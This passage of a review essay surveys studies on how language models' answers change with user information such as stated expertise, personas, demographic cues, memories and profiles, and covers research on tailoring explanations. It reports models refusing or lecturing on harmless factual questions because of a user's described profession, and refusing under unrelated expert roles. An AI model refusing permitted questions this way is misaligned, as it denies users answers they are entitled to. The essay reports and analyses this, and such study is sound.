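| PubMedQA | 53.2 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 41.4 |
| GPQA | 54.7 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| TabFact | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| TriviaQA | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |

Overall, the senior expert did not get more accurate answers than the junior asker. Across the three Claude models and five sets of questions, the junior got the more accurate answers in 10 of 15 comparisons. Only four of the differences were statistically significant. All four were in the oldest model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and three favoured the junior. The exception was GPQA, the hardest set, where Claude 3 Sonnet scored 37.8% for the expert and 33.0% for the junior.

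Reading ability affected accuracy more than seniority did. As with the biographies, accuracy fell for users at the bottom of the scale without rising for those at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.8% on GPQA for advanced readers and 48.5% for beginners, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8% and 31.0% respectively on PubMedQA. The models often gave beginners a wrong answer or redirected them to simpler material.

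Descriptions of the user's beliefs lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy on SimpleQA roughly halved both for a casual reader who accepts whatever Wikipedia says and for a sceptic who demands primary sources. Mowshowitz advised readers to make the model think they can check its answer, and the sceptic does so about as forcefully as anyone could. Since accuracy fell for the sceptic too, the casual reader's result gives little support to the idea that models give their best answers only to people who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

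Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 questions on which describing a random asker had changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 868 cases the model said it didn't know the answer, often to a question it had answered correctly without a description. In 565 it remarked that the question didn't suit the person, and in 206 it refused for that reason. For example, it didn't say who invented the hovercraft when the user was described as a Colombian swimmer. When a user described as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, it lectured them on illegal activities. In 35 cases it answered as if it were the person described.

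Most of these failures have little to do with how clever the user seems. An orthodontist who asks about the Danube gets a poor answer because her profession is unrelated to the question, and her degree doesn't help. Anyone who adds a credential to every question risks the same mismatch whenever the question is outside their field.

Asking for accuracy in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) removes much of the problem. Without a system prompt, a random asker changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of the original figure. With a prompt that called the model an objective question-answering assistant and asked for accurate, clear and concise responses, the change was 0.3%. The same prompt helped the older Claude 3 Sonnet much less, reducing the change from 89% to 58%. The scores given earlier in this section all come from runs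 that included this prompt. For a developer with a reasonably capable model, asking for accuracy is therefore a more direct solution than finding out who the user is.

### Whether the user states the trait or the model infers it

The experiments described so far all stated the user's trait explicitly. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait has the same effect when the model learns of it in other ways. They conveyed a user's age, gender or ethnicity through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. They put the names and statements in either the system prompt or the user's message, and took the earlier conversations from either real people or a language model. Seven models gave more than ten million responses in total to requests for advice, judgements and political writing.

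Answers to the same requests were strongly correlated across the different cues, but the cues led to different conclusions about who gets treated differently. Across 24 combinations of a task and a trait, responses differed significantly between groups in 20 when users stated the trait in their message, but in only one when a name in the system prompt conveyed it. Earlier conversations with real people, the most natural of the cues, produced differences in nine. On two tasks, explicit labels swapped the positions that Black and White users had when the model saw only their conversations.

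Most of these tasks have no correct answer, but accuracy can be measured on two. One is judging whether a medical claim is true. The other is judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, scored against a Reddit community's verdict. Any cue lowered agreement with the Reddit verdict, by up to seven percentage points. Stating a trait or giving a name in the user's message also lowered accuracy on the medical claims.

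Weeber and colleagues suggest that when users explicitly state their group, models treat this as a sign that they want it taken into account. They also infer that a name or a chat history doesn't activate the same internal representation as an explicit label. Neplenbroek's earlier experiments showed that probes can detect a group from the topics a user brings up, but this evidently doesn't change the answers the way naming the group would.

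None of these traits is expertise, but the result bears on the experiments about education. Those used stated biographies, the kind of cue that most often had an effect here, so they probably overstate what happens to a user whose schooling the model has to guess from a few messages. Dialect, which users reveal without choosing to in every message they write, may be an exception. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a parallel study, included requests that a model had translated from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English. Weeber and colleagues summarise that study as finding stronger effects from dialect and explicit statements than from names and conversation histories.

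### Tests on models from 2026

The penalties from 2024 may no longer apply. GPT-4, Claude 3 and the first Llama 3 models are now old, and the later of the two Claude Sonnet models that Akpinar's group tested was much steadier than the earlier one. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five inexpensive current models on a related problem, whether an answer leaves out something the user needs.

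In each of 100 everyday scenarios, the assistant has a few saved facts about the user and receives a question that doesn't mention the danger involved. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator so that it stays dry, and a good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. Two LLM judges, which can't see what else the assistant remembers about the user, check whether the answer includes the critical points. An answer counts as incomplete only if both judges agree that the same point is missing. The table shows the percentage of incomplete answers when the assistant has only the scenario's facts and when it also has one of three additions.

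| Model | Facts only | Irrelevant details | User works in the relevant profession | User is anxious and bad with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 28 | 20 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Cahyono had predicted that professionals would get more complete answers, but none of the five models gave them more complete answers, and GPT-6 Luna gave them significantly less complete ones. Some of these omissions could be harmless, since a model may reasonably skip a warning that an electrician already knows. But the result is evidence against the idea that these models try harder when they believe they are talking to an expert.

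Anxious users who struggle with numbers did worse than users with irrelevant details in every row, and the difference was statistically significant for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. According to the memory, detailed information overwhelms these users, which comes close to a request for less of it. With memories of this kind, between 61% and 78% of DeepSeek's written reasoning records contained a decision to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% when the memory held only the facts. Describing the user as less educated or as a non-native speaker had little effect.

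This is encouraging for people like Alexei, though it measures omissions, not wrong answers, and no domain expert checked which points are critical. Laypeople may fare worse on medical questions. Cahyono cites two other benchmarks from 2026. In IatroBench, answers were less complete for laypeople than for physicians, and in MIRA, they were less complete for users with low health literacy. But a gap between laypeople and physicians can arise because laypeople get worse answers than usual, because physicians get better ones, or both.

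### Telling the model that it is the expert

Advice to users often confuses telling a model that the user is an expert with telling the model that it is one. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested both on 2,410 multiple-choice questions with several families of open models. They tried 162 roles, from mother to software engineer, and wrote each both as the model's role ("You are a lawyer") and as the user's ("You are talking to a lawyer"). No role significantly beat the plain question, and some lowered accuracy, though most had no significant effect. Naming the user's role worked slightly better than naming the model's, but the difference was small.

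Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raises accuracy considerably, but that classifiers trained to pick the role in advance often did no better than random choice. This may explain why so many people believe in these prompts. Suppose a model gets some question right 60% of the time, and changing the opening line only gives it another try at the same odds. A user who tries five openings will see at least one right answer with probability $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%, and will probably credit whatever line came before it. Normius's buzzword may have worked in the same way.

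Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school, repeated the test on harder questions and newer models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Google 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and ran each question 25 times with each prompt. On the science questions, no expert role reliably helped any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other set, expert roles improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by up to nine percentage points, but produced nine significant losses and no significant gains across the other five models. The standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline also included some praise.

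Roles that imply ignorance did more harm. The researchers told models to be a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, and all three lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on the science questions. The one odd exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained about ten points when told to be a young child. A model that answers badly when told to be a toddler is mostly following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how it would answer a toddler's question.

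However, assigning a model an unrelated expert role can cause failures similar to those seen when a user mentions their profession. When given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, typically citing a lack of expertise. Akpinar's orthodontist received the same objection, although her profession was meant to describe the user rather than the model. A model that confuses the user's role with its own can treat the user's background as a limit on what it knows.

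### The writer and the writing

In ordinary use, experts and beginners describe the same problem differently. A beginner asks why her tomatoes are dying, while an experienced gardener reports brown rings on the lower leaves after two wet weeks and gets a better answer because she has described the symptoms. Comparing the answers the two groups get therefore can't show that seeming expert makes a model's answers more accurate. Testing that requires rewriting questions to change how expert the user seems while keeping the information about the problem the same.

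*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 85.7% with the original wording to 80.8% with the highest rate of typing errors. Rewording the questions in the English of second-language speakers lowered the score more, to 73.7% for the English of French speakers and 68.8% for that of Arabic speakers. DeepSeek-3.2's scores dropped by similar amounts.

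These losses are far larger than any GPT-4 showed when an unaltered question followed a biography in broken English. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that the wording of a question matters more than who wrote it. Rewording an exam question may remove a distinction that the right answer depends on, which would lower accuracy even if the model inferred nothing about the user. We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much of the loss arises this way. Researchers could test this by asking people to answer the reworded questions, or by adding a statement that a native speaker wrote them and checking whether the model's accuracy recovers.

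For open-ended writing tasks, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to hold the request constant while varying how well it was written. They took real Chinese requests that people had typed to chatbots and had a model translate each into English at several levels of proficiency. The levels covered content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling, each on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models, and an LLM judge scored the responses from 1 to 5. They gave the judge a good translation of the original request so that it would score each response against what the user had meant to ask.

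One extra point on a dimension of fluency raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points. If the effect is even along the scale, going from bottom to top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Responses didn't reproduce the user's spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did mirror weak organisation and a limited vocabulary. The judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with human raters' scores.

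Much of that effect probably comes from how clearly the prompt conveys the request. Content and mechanics had the largest effects, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these two capture how clearly the user communicates the request. Vocabulary and grammar had smaller effects, though they ought to reveal a writer's education at least as well. The instructions for the lowest level of content called for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas, which give a model less to work with. The translations may also have lost some detail, since human raters gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning.

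When the researchers compared pairs of prompts with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse responses. If the model simply gave better answers to people who write like experts, all five qualities should have helped. The remaining advantage is useful because users can clarify a request or correct its spelling without pretending to be anyone else, and it doesn't require the model to infer anything about them.

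Users can also write like experts without being experts. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people worked through exam questions with an assistant. The novices' requests were longer than the experts', contained more jargon and looked more expert to the judge. This was because novices copied the wording of the exam, often verbatim and against instructions. An assistant that inferred expertise from the writing would have mistaken the novices for experts and given them short answers full of technical terms.

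## When information about the user helps a task and when it intrudes

The correct answer to a question can depend on facts about the user that the question leaves out. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. For most healthy adults, a few days at the recommended dose is fine. But if she takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, she should avoid ibuprofen unless her doctor agrees, because the two together can cause serious bleeding.

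A stored note that a user takes warfarin is information the task needs. If the model could answer her question only with yes or no, neither answer would be right for everyone who asked it, so knowing about the user would help even if answers were judged only on correctness. A good generic response avoids much of this problem by including a warning for people who take blood thinners. The note then adds most when the user doesn't know that her tablets are a blood thinner, and so wouldn't realise that the warning applies to her.

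Other questions have no useful generic answer. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a test in which half of the 1,000 questions require information from the user's earlier conversations. A model without that history can only guess. Even with it, three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters got between 24% and 50% of these questions right, depending on how the researchers supplied the history. A running summary alone worked worst (24–28%), and a summary together with the text of one earlier session worked best (44–50%). Summaries probably leave out many of the details needed to answer the questions.

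### An adviser that knows the student

The right answer to a question about university rules often depends on the student's degree or year. Movidi and Russell (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, tested whether a student-advising chatbot called AiVisor works better with this information. An agent copies the student's degree information from the university portal. The system then searches the university's policies, catalogues and FAQs for relevant passages, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes the answer.

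The researchers compared ten versions of the system. They varied whether the model had a role prompt, whether the student's details influenced the search, and whether those details appeared in the final prompt. They used twelve real advising questions, each with a single answer that a faculty adviser had checked, and had 100 simulated users ask a random selection of them. They deliberately favoured questions that call for exact standard wording, to make the test hard for personalisation. These are some of the average scores:

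| Metric | What it measures | With student's details | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short word sequences shared with the checked answer | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words shared in the same order | 0.256 | 0.242 |
| METEOR | Shared words, counting synonyms and word stems | 0.361 | 0.251 |
| BERTScore | Closeness in meaning, according to another language model | 0.841 | 0.848 |
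| Faithfulness | Whether the retrieved passages support the answer | 0.711 | 0.655 |

Movidi and Russell's index of reasoning combines ratings of faithfulness, relevance to the question, factual correctness, and how much of the retrieved text the answer needed. They conclude that personalisation improved reasoning but made answers less similar in meaning to the checked reference answers. They regard that loss as an artefact, since the reference answers were written for no particular student, and an answer that is right for a particular student scores lower for differing from them.

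That explanation is plausible, but these metrics can't confirm it. BERTScore would also fall if the answer mentioned the student's major needlessly or applied the wrong rule. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out either problem, because an answer can faithfully repeat a passage about somebody else's degree programme. The researchers could settle the question by writing a separate reference answer for each student and asking advisers to mark the responses, which nobody rated in this study.

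The gain in reasoning is also less certain than the conclusion suggests. In the statistical model that separates the factors, adding the student's details to either the search or the prompt lowered the reasoning index, and only some combinations with a role prompt had a positive effect. The published coefficients add up to a lower reasoning index for the complete system than for the one with a role prompt and no student details. Yet the complete system had the highest overall average, which Movidi and Russell attribute to its reasoning and its use of sources.

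Personalisation reportedly helped most when the answer depended on "who the user is or what rules apply to their situation". When students asked for a generic fact, details about them added qualifications without changing the main answer. A few answers became too narrow when both the search and the prompt included these details. This pattern makes sense, but with only twelve questions it is closer to a hypothesis than a measured result.

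### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Information about the user can get in the way when the answer doesn't depend on the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models with a user profile, with memories of earlier conversations, with both and with neither. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, job, income, health and mood. The researchers rewrote questions from three standard tests as things a user might say. For example, a 28-year-old who works in the culinary arts and once enjoyed the food in Paris asks about the causes of the French Revolution.

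Adding the profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on GSM8K (mathematical word problems), CSQA (common-sense questions) and MMLU. The usual drop was smaller, though the researchers give accuracy figures for only three of the models. In Akpinar's experiments, too, describing a random asker often lowered accuracy and never significantly raised it.

Far more often, the profile led to irrelevant personal details without making the answer wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained to a retired police officer how GDP differs from GNP, then compared GDP to crime statistics. It told a student who had asked about balance sheets that she might consider counselling. An LLM judge scored responses from 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary personal details. Nearly every response without user information scored 100, while responses with a profile averaged 51. The study's headline figure for irrelevant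 personalisation, a 45.9% degradation, refers to this score, not to accuracy. Human raters found responses with a profile slightly more useful, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for those without.

The scores with a profile varied widely between models:

| Family | Scores with a profile |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini 97, GPT-5.4 86 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 48, Flash 80, Pro 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 27 |
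| Meta (Llama 3.1) | 8B 40, 70B 46 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3) | 4B 47, 8B 56, 14B 53, 32B 60 |

The researchers say that larger open models resist irrelevant personalisation better. The trend is weak, since Qwen's 14B model did worse than its 8B model, and it doesn't extend to OpenAI's or Google's models. The differences between individual models may not be reliable. With a profile and three retrieved memories, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 79 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 16 in the main results. In a later check with the same number of memories, Gemini scores 20 and Claude scores 51.

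A profile can also make advice worse in a less visible way, by removing options that the user would have wanted to see. In one study, researchers put 100 open-ended questions to models on behalf of 50 invented users, pooled the suggestions, and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each user. On average, the models offered 81% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 44% with one. For a question about extra income, they mostly suggested online surveys and other small digital tasks to users aged 22 or under, and they suggested consulting less often to users in poor health. The size of the overall effect is uncertain, because a regression in the same study puts the loss from adding a profile at only about 5.5 percentage points.

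### Questions that resemble the user's history

The risk is greater when a question is close to something the user has talked about. For the other half of PFQABench, Sun and colleagues used factual questions that require combining several pieces of information from Wikipedia. For each user, they picked a question similar in topic to the user's earlier conversations, which didn't contain the answer. The three models got only 9% to 40% of these questions right with the history in their prompts. A correction that removes the history's influence wherever it seems harmful raised accuracy to about 80% in most cases, which suggests that the models could already answer most of the questions.

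The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a product. The prompts instructed the models to answer from the chat history or the summary, neither of which contained the answer. A model that followed this instruction would either find no answer or take something unsuitable from the conversations. The main results also omit the natural baseline, the models' accuracy without any history.

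Sun and colleagues explain the errors by what they call entanglement. Let $h$ be the model's activations when it answers without the user's history, and $h'$ its activations with the history:

$$h' = h + v_u$$

Here $v_u$ is the shift that the history causes. Sun and colleagues propose that this shift overlaps with the directions in which the model represents facts, so that pushing the model towards the user's interests also pushes it towards a wrong answer. If the shift were at right angles to those directions, it could change the tone of an answer without changing its facts.

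As evidence, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations with and without the history. The activations differed more when the personalised answer was wrong than when it was right. But they averaged these activations over the words of the response, and a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so some difference would appear whatever caused the error. A comparison across layers is more informative. The history changed the likelihood of the correct answer mainly in the upper layers, lowering it when the history led to an error and raising it when the model needed the history. This shows where the effect occurs, but not that entanglement causes it.

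The same researchers tested whether such errors pass to people who learn from a chatbot, using small language models in place of people. Versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters played a middle-school pupil and questioned a larger model, the teacher, about 100 facts they had got wrong on their own. Pupils whose teacher had a user's chat history gave final answers that were 10.5% less accurate on average. However, the teacher without a history was instructed to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the teacher with a history was instructed to answer concisely from the chats. A short answer gives a pupil less to learn from, so we can't tell how much of the loss the history caused.

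In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) studied memory systems that retrieve stored material for each new question. They distinguish three kinds of over-personalisation. Irrelevance is bringing in personal details the question doesn't call for. Repetition is giving nearly the same response to different questions because the model keeps using the same memories. Sycophancy includes accepting a user's false claims and agreeing that the user said something they never said.

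The 1,700 test questions are based on long conversations involving 20 speakers. Some are unrelated to anything the user has discussed, such as a keen cook's question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others are baits, which seem related to the user but aren't. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly, and a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew.

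Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61% across six models and four memory systems. On the baits, GPT-4o mini scored nearly 100 without memory, 59 with a simple system that retrieves passages from past conversations, and 37 with two more elaborate systems. Repetition also increased, although some of it may be legitimate because the same fact about a person can be relevant to several questions.

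These scores are useful for comparing memory systems on difficult questions, but they don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues kept a question only if reviewers found the response with memory inappropriate compared with the response without it. They also prompted the model to act as the user's friend and to use relevant memories to make its response "personalized and engaging".

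### Deciding which facts to use

Whether memory helps or intrudes depends largely on selection, the step that decides whether a stored fact bears on a request. Most of the systems described here first look for memories that resemble the question, by turning both into lists of numbers and retrieving the memories whose numbers are closest. The baits show why this isn't enough. MemU, one of the elaborate systems, retrieved memories with an average similarity of about 80% to questions on which it should have used none. The systems retrieved memories even when a question was completely unrelated to the user's history.

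Suppose the model has two stored facts about the woman who asks about ibuprofen. She takes warfarin, and her first job was packing ibuprofen in a factory. A search by similarity may well rank the factory job higher, because only that memory mentions ibuprofen. A better test is whether changing a fact would change the best answer. If she had packed biscuits instead, the advice would be the same, so the model should ignore the job. If she didn't take warfarin, the advice would change from avoiding ibuprofen to taking it as directed, so the model must use that fact.

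Using the factory job might only add a pointless remark, but it might also lead the model to assume that she already knew about the drug and shorten the warnings. Leaving out the warfarin would be far worse, because the model could give dangerous advice. The confidence the system requires before using a fact should therefore depend on the stakes, as it does with guesses about a user's expertise. Using a fact is worthwhile when the chance that it matters exceeds $C/(B+C)$, where $B$ is the benefit of using it if it matters and $C$ is the harm from using it if it doesn't.

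If missing a drug interaction is 99 times as bad as mentioning the user's medicine unnecessarily, the system should use what it knows about the medicine whenever there is more than a 1% chance that it matters. With a hobby, leaving it out when it matters might be only as bad as mentioning it when it doesn't, and then the system should use it only when the chance that it matters is above 50%.

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores for avoiding irrelevant personal details with two memory systems, Mem0 and simple retrieval. Mem0 extracts important information from conversations and stores it as short notes, a step that simple retrieval lacks. Without memory, the model scored nearly 100 on both kinds of question.

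| Treatment of retrieved memories | Mem0, unrelated | Mem0, baits | Simple retrieval, unrelated | Simple retrieval, baits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 46 | 78 | 59 |
| Remind the model to keep only useful memories | 84 | 65 | 77 | 53 |
| Answer, criticise the use of memory, rewrite | 48 | 42 | 81 | 57 |
| Reason about relevance, with worked examples | 89 | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| Condense into up to five findings | 53 | 49 | 74 | 52 |
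| Extract relevant notes and drop the rest | 85 | 69 | 81 | 54 |

Filtering helped considerably with Mem0, but with simple retrieval all five methods lowered the score on the baits. The three that worked best with Mem0 also made the systems worse at using relevant memories, lowering scores by as much as 8.5 points on LoCoMo, a test of recall based on the same long conversations. A filter strict enough to remove the memory of the factory job may sometimes remove the memory of the warfarin too. Criticising and rewriting, or condensing the memories into findings, left recall about the same but improved the overall score for over-personalisation by less than seven points.

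Asking a model to consider whether it needs the user's information can work well on clearly impersonal questions. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, five models had to do this before answering. With both a profile and memories available, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22 to 81. But a model that ignored every profile would score perfectly on these questions, so a fair test of whether a model can tell when to use the profile also needs questions that require it.

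A system can also decide not to retrieve memories. The same study used a router, a step that decides from the question whether to search the user's memories. This may explain why memories alone caused little intrusion in that study, with scores between 85 and 100, but a great deal in *OP-Bench*. The router didn't control the profile, which was always included in the prompt in the profile conditions. The study identifies profiles as the main cause of irrelevant personalisation, but part of the difference between profiles and memories may come from the router. For the ibuprofen question, a router would have to classify drug advice as dependent on the person, since the question doesn't mention other medicines.

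Sun and colleagues switch off personalisation inside the model. At one of the upper layers, a probe estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that the user's history is distorting a factual answer. The strictest version of their method removes the history's effect whenever this estimate reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\tilde{h} = \begin{cases} h' - v_u & \text{if } \hat{p} \ge \tau \\ h' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

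A gentler version steers the activations towards those typical of correct factual answers when $\hat{p}$ is high, and towards those typical of correct personal answers when it is low. A mixed version steers gently below the threshold and removes the history's effect above it. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B with simple retrieval:

| Method | Questions that need the history | Factual questions |
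|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.6 | 8.8 |
| Removal above the threshold | 25.6 | 80.8 |
| Gentle steering | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Mixed | 34.8 | 80.4 |

The mixed version recovers most of the factual accuracy and loses less than one point on questions that need the history. This is a much better tradeoff than the text filters achieved, although the tests differ. The mixed version requires access to the model's activations, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves.

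The probe's task was also unusually easy. Sun and colleagues trained it on the two kinds of question in their own benchmark, which come from different sources and differ in many ways besides whether they need the history. The probe may have learnt only to tell questions about the user's life from encyclopaedia questions. The ibuprofen question needs both a general fact about drugs and a personal fact about warfarin. If the probe classed it as factual, the method would remove the personal fact that makes the answer safe.

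A profile could still narrow advice even if a model were given only the relevant information. After the five models had assessed whether they needed the profile and memories, they still offered only 36% to 53% of the useful suggestions. A young person's age is relevant to how they might earn extra money, so a filter should keep it. The model then errs by leaving out consulting because of the user's age, instead of explaining what a 22-year-old would need to do it.

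## Tailoring explanations and messages to the reader

Two people can need the same facts explained in different ways. A 22-year-old who asks about consulting may need to hear what an invoice is, while a retired manager can skip that part. Researchers in education, health and marketing studied this kind of tailoring long before chatbots could do it. Their work tests whether tailoring helps and gives a rough idea of how much improvement to expect.

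### When different readers need different versions

Knowing the user is useful for tailoring an explanation only if different people do best with different versions. This requires a trait-by-treatment interaction, meaning that the benefit of one version over another differs between kinds of people. An interaction alone isn't enough, because the same version could still be best for everyone.

Suppose half of a group of readers call themselves visual and half call themselves verbal. They learn how a pump works from an explanation that either includes diagrams or consists only of text, and then they all take the same test. These are their average scores, which are invented:

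| Reader | With diagrams | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 80 | 60 |
| Verbal | 70 | 65 |

Diagrams add 20 points for visual readers and 5 for verbal readers. This is a large interaction, but both groups do better with diagrams, so giving everyone diagrams produces the highest possible average, 75. Giving each reader the version that matches their description lowers the average to 72.5, because the verbal readers lose five points.

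An experimenter could easily miss the harm that matching does. If she compares readers who got the matching version with readers who got the other one, matching appears better, by 72.5 to 65, because the comparison leaves out the option of giving everyone diagrams.

Now suppose that verbal readers score 70 with text and 65 with diagrams. Matching the format to the reader then gives an average of 75, and giving everyone diagrams gives 72.5, so tailoring helps by 2.5 points. Comparing matched with mismatched readers would show a gap of 12.5, five times the true gain. The gain is small because diagrams are the better format for half the readers, and the other half score only five points lower with them than with text.

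Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, describe what an experiment must do to show that tailoring to a trait works. Researchers must sort learners by the trait, randomly assign the learners in each group to at least two teaching methods, and give them all the same final test. The method that works best for one group must then differ from the one that works best for another. On a graph with the groups on the horizontal axis, the lines for the two methods cross. If the methods are on that axis instead, the lines for the groups may cross even when one method is best for everybody, as they would for the scores in the table.

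Pashler and colleagues accept one possible exception. Sorting people could still be worthwhile if a method helps one group and makes no difference to another. This matters for explanations because extra detail takes time to read. An expert who learns nothing from a long introduction would be better off without it, even if it doesn't lower her test score.

### What studies of human readers found

Advocates of learning styles hold that people learn better when teaching suits their preferred way of taking in information. Schools and universities have widely adopted the idea, and companies sell tests to diagnose pupils' styles. Pashler and colleagues found only one experiment that arguably met their conditions, and several well-designed ones that contradicted the idea.

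The one possible success is a study by Robert Sternberg and colleagues, in which gifted high school students took a psychology course that emphasised analytical, creative or practical thinking, or memory. Those whose classes suited their strongest ability did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But this result came from only about a third of the original 324 students. The researchers also removed outliers without saying why and did not report the plain scores. They compared matched students with mismatched ones, which can favour matching even when one kind of class is best for everyone.

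The negative studies are more convincing. Laura Massa and Richard Mayer gave students a computer lesson on electronics, with help screens that added either text or diagrams. Questionnaires about the students' preferences predicted which kind of help they chose. But students didn't learn more from the kind they preferred, and nearly 20 measures of style and ability didn't predict which kind would help a student learn more. In another experiment, 123 trainee hospital doctors learnt no better when the order of problem and explanation suited their learning style.

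People's preferences about explanations can therefore be real and stable without showing what helps them learn. A user profile that records "prefers visual explanations" may help a model please the user, but this research gives little reason to expect the user to understand more.

Pashler and colleagues had too few usable experiments to calculate an average effect. Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger later pooled 21 studies in *Is It Really a Neuromyth?* (2024) and found that learners with matched instruction scored 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher. But only 26% of the outcome measures showed the crossover that tailoring requires, so much of the average advantage may be like the 7.5 points in the pump example, where giving everyone diagrams was the better policy.

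Prior knowledge is a much better reason to tailor an explanation. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews work showing that teaching methods that help novices can lose their advantage or even do harm as learners gain knowledge. The usual explanation concerns working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A novice needs a worked example because he doesn't know which step comes next. Someone who knows the procedure still has to read the example and check it against what she knows, which uses up attention without teaching her anything.

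Motivation may contribute too. A blog post for teachers, Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, suggests that support makes novices feel more competent but can make experts feel less autonomous. It discusses a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners. The crossover does occur in these results, with novices learning more when given more assistance, by 0.51 standard deviations, and learners with high prior knowledge doing better with less, by 0.43.

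Those figures allow a rough estimate of what tailoring to expertise could add. Suppose half the learners are novices and everyone gets the version with more assistance, which is slightly better for the group as a whole. This version is already the best one for novices, but the others each lose 0.43 standard deviations. Perfect tailoring would remove that loss, a gain of about 0.21 averaged over all learners. If four in five learners are novices, the gain falls to about 0.09. It would be smaller still if some learners were misclassified, or if tailoring were compared with a version that lets experts skip the help.

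Health researchers have tested tailoring on a larger scale. They typically ask people about their habits and beliefs, then send each person a leaflet or letter based on the answers. In *Does Tailoring Matter?*, Seth Noar, Christina Benac and Melissa Harris (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed materials with 58,454 participants. Tailoring had an average correlation of 0.074 with healthier behaviour, equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, that would mean about 54% of those who got tailored materials and 46% of the rest.

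Such a difference can be worthwhile when a cheap letter goes to thousands of people. However, the effect varied with what the comparison group received, and a tailored leaflet will look more effective when compared with no leaflet than with a good standard one. Tailored materials may also contain facts about the person, such as how much they smoke, so the average effect doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting the style. Someone who adapts a chatbot's explanations to its users should expect a small average gain of this order, and a claim of a much larger gain would need strong evidence.

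### Adapting a model's replies to the user's expertise

The research on people favours tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise, so chatbots that do this have the best chance of a real gain. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* tested a workplace assistant that answers questions about a company's software for managing customer data. The personalised version gave novices detailed, step-by-step explanations with little jargon, and gave experts short, technical ones. "Passive" means that users couldn't adjust the personalisation themselves.

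The researchers had first tried to detect expertise from the length, jargon and readability of people's questions. For the experiment, they instead inferred each person's expertise in each area of the software from their job and experience, using a table they had drawn up with experts. This way, novices who copied the exam's wording into their questions were not mistaken for experts.

Sixteen users took two sets of eight questions from certification exams, with ten minutes for each set. They used the personalised assistant for one set and the ordinary assistant for the other, and a coin toss decided the order. Three experts never consulted the assistant, which left 13 people. These are the average percentages of correct answers on questions for which they did consult it:

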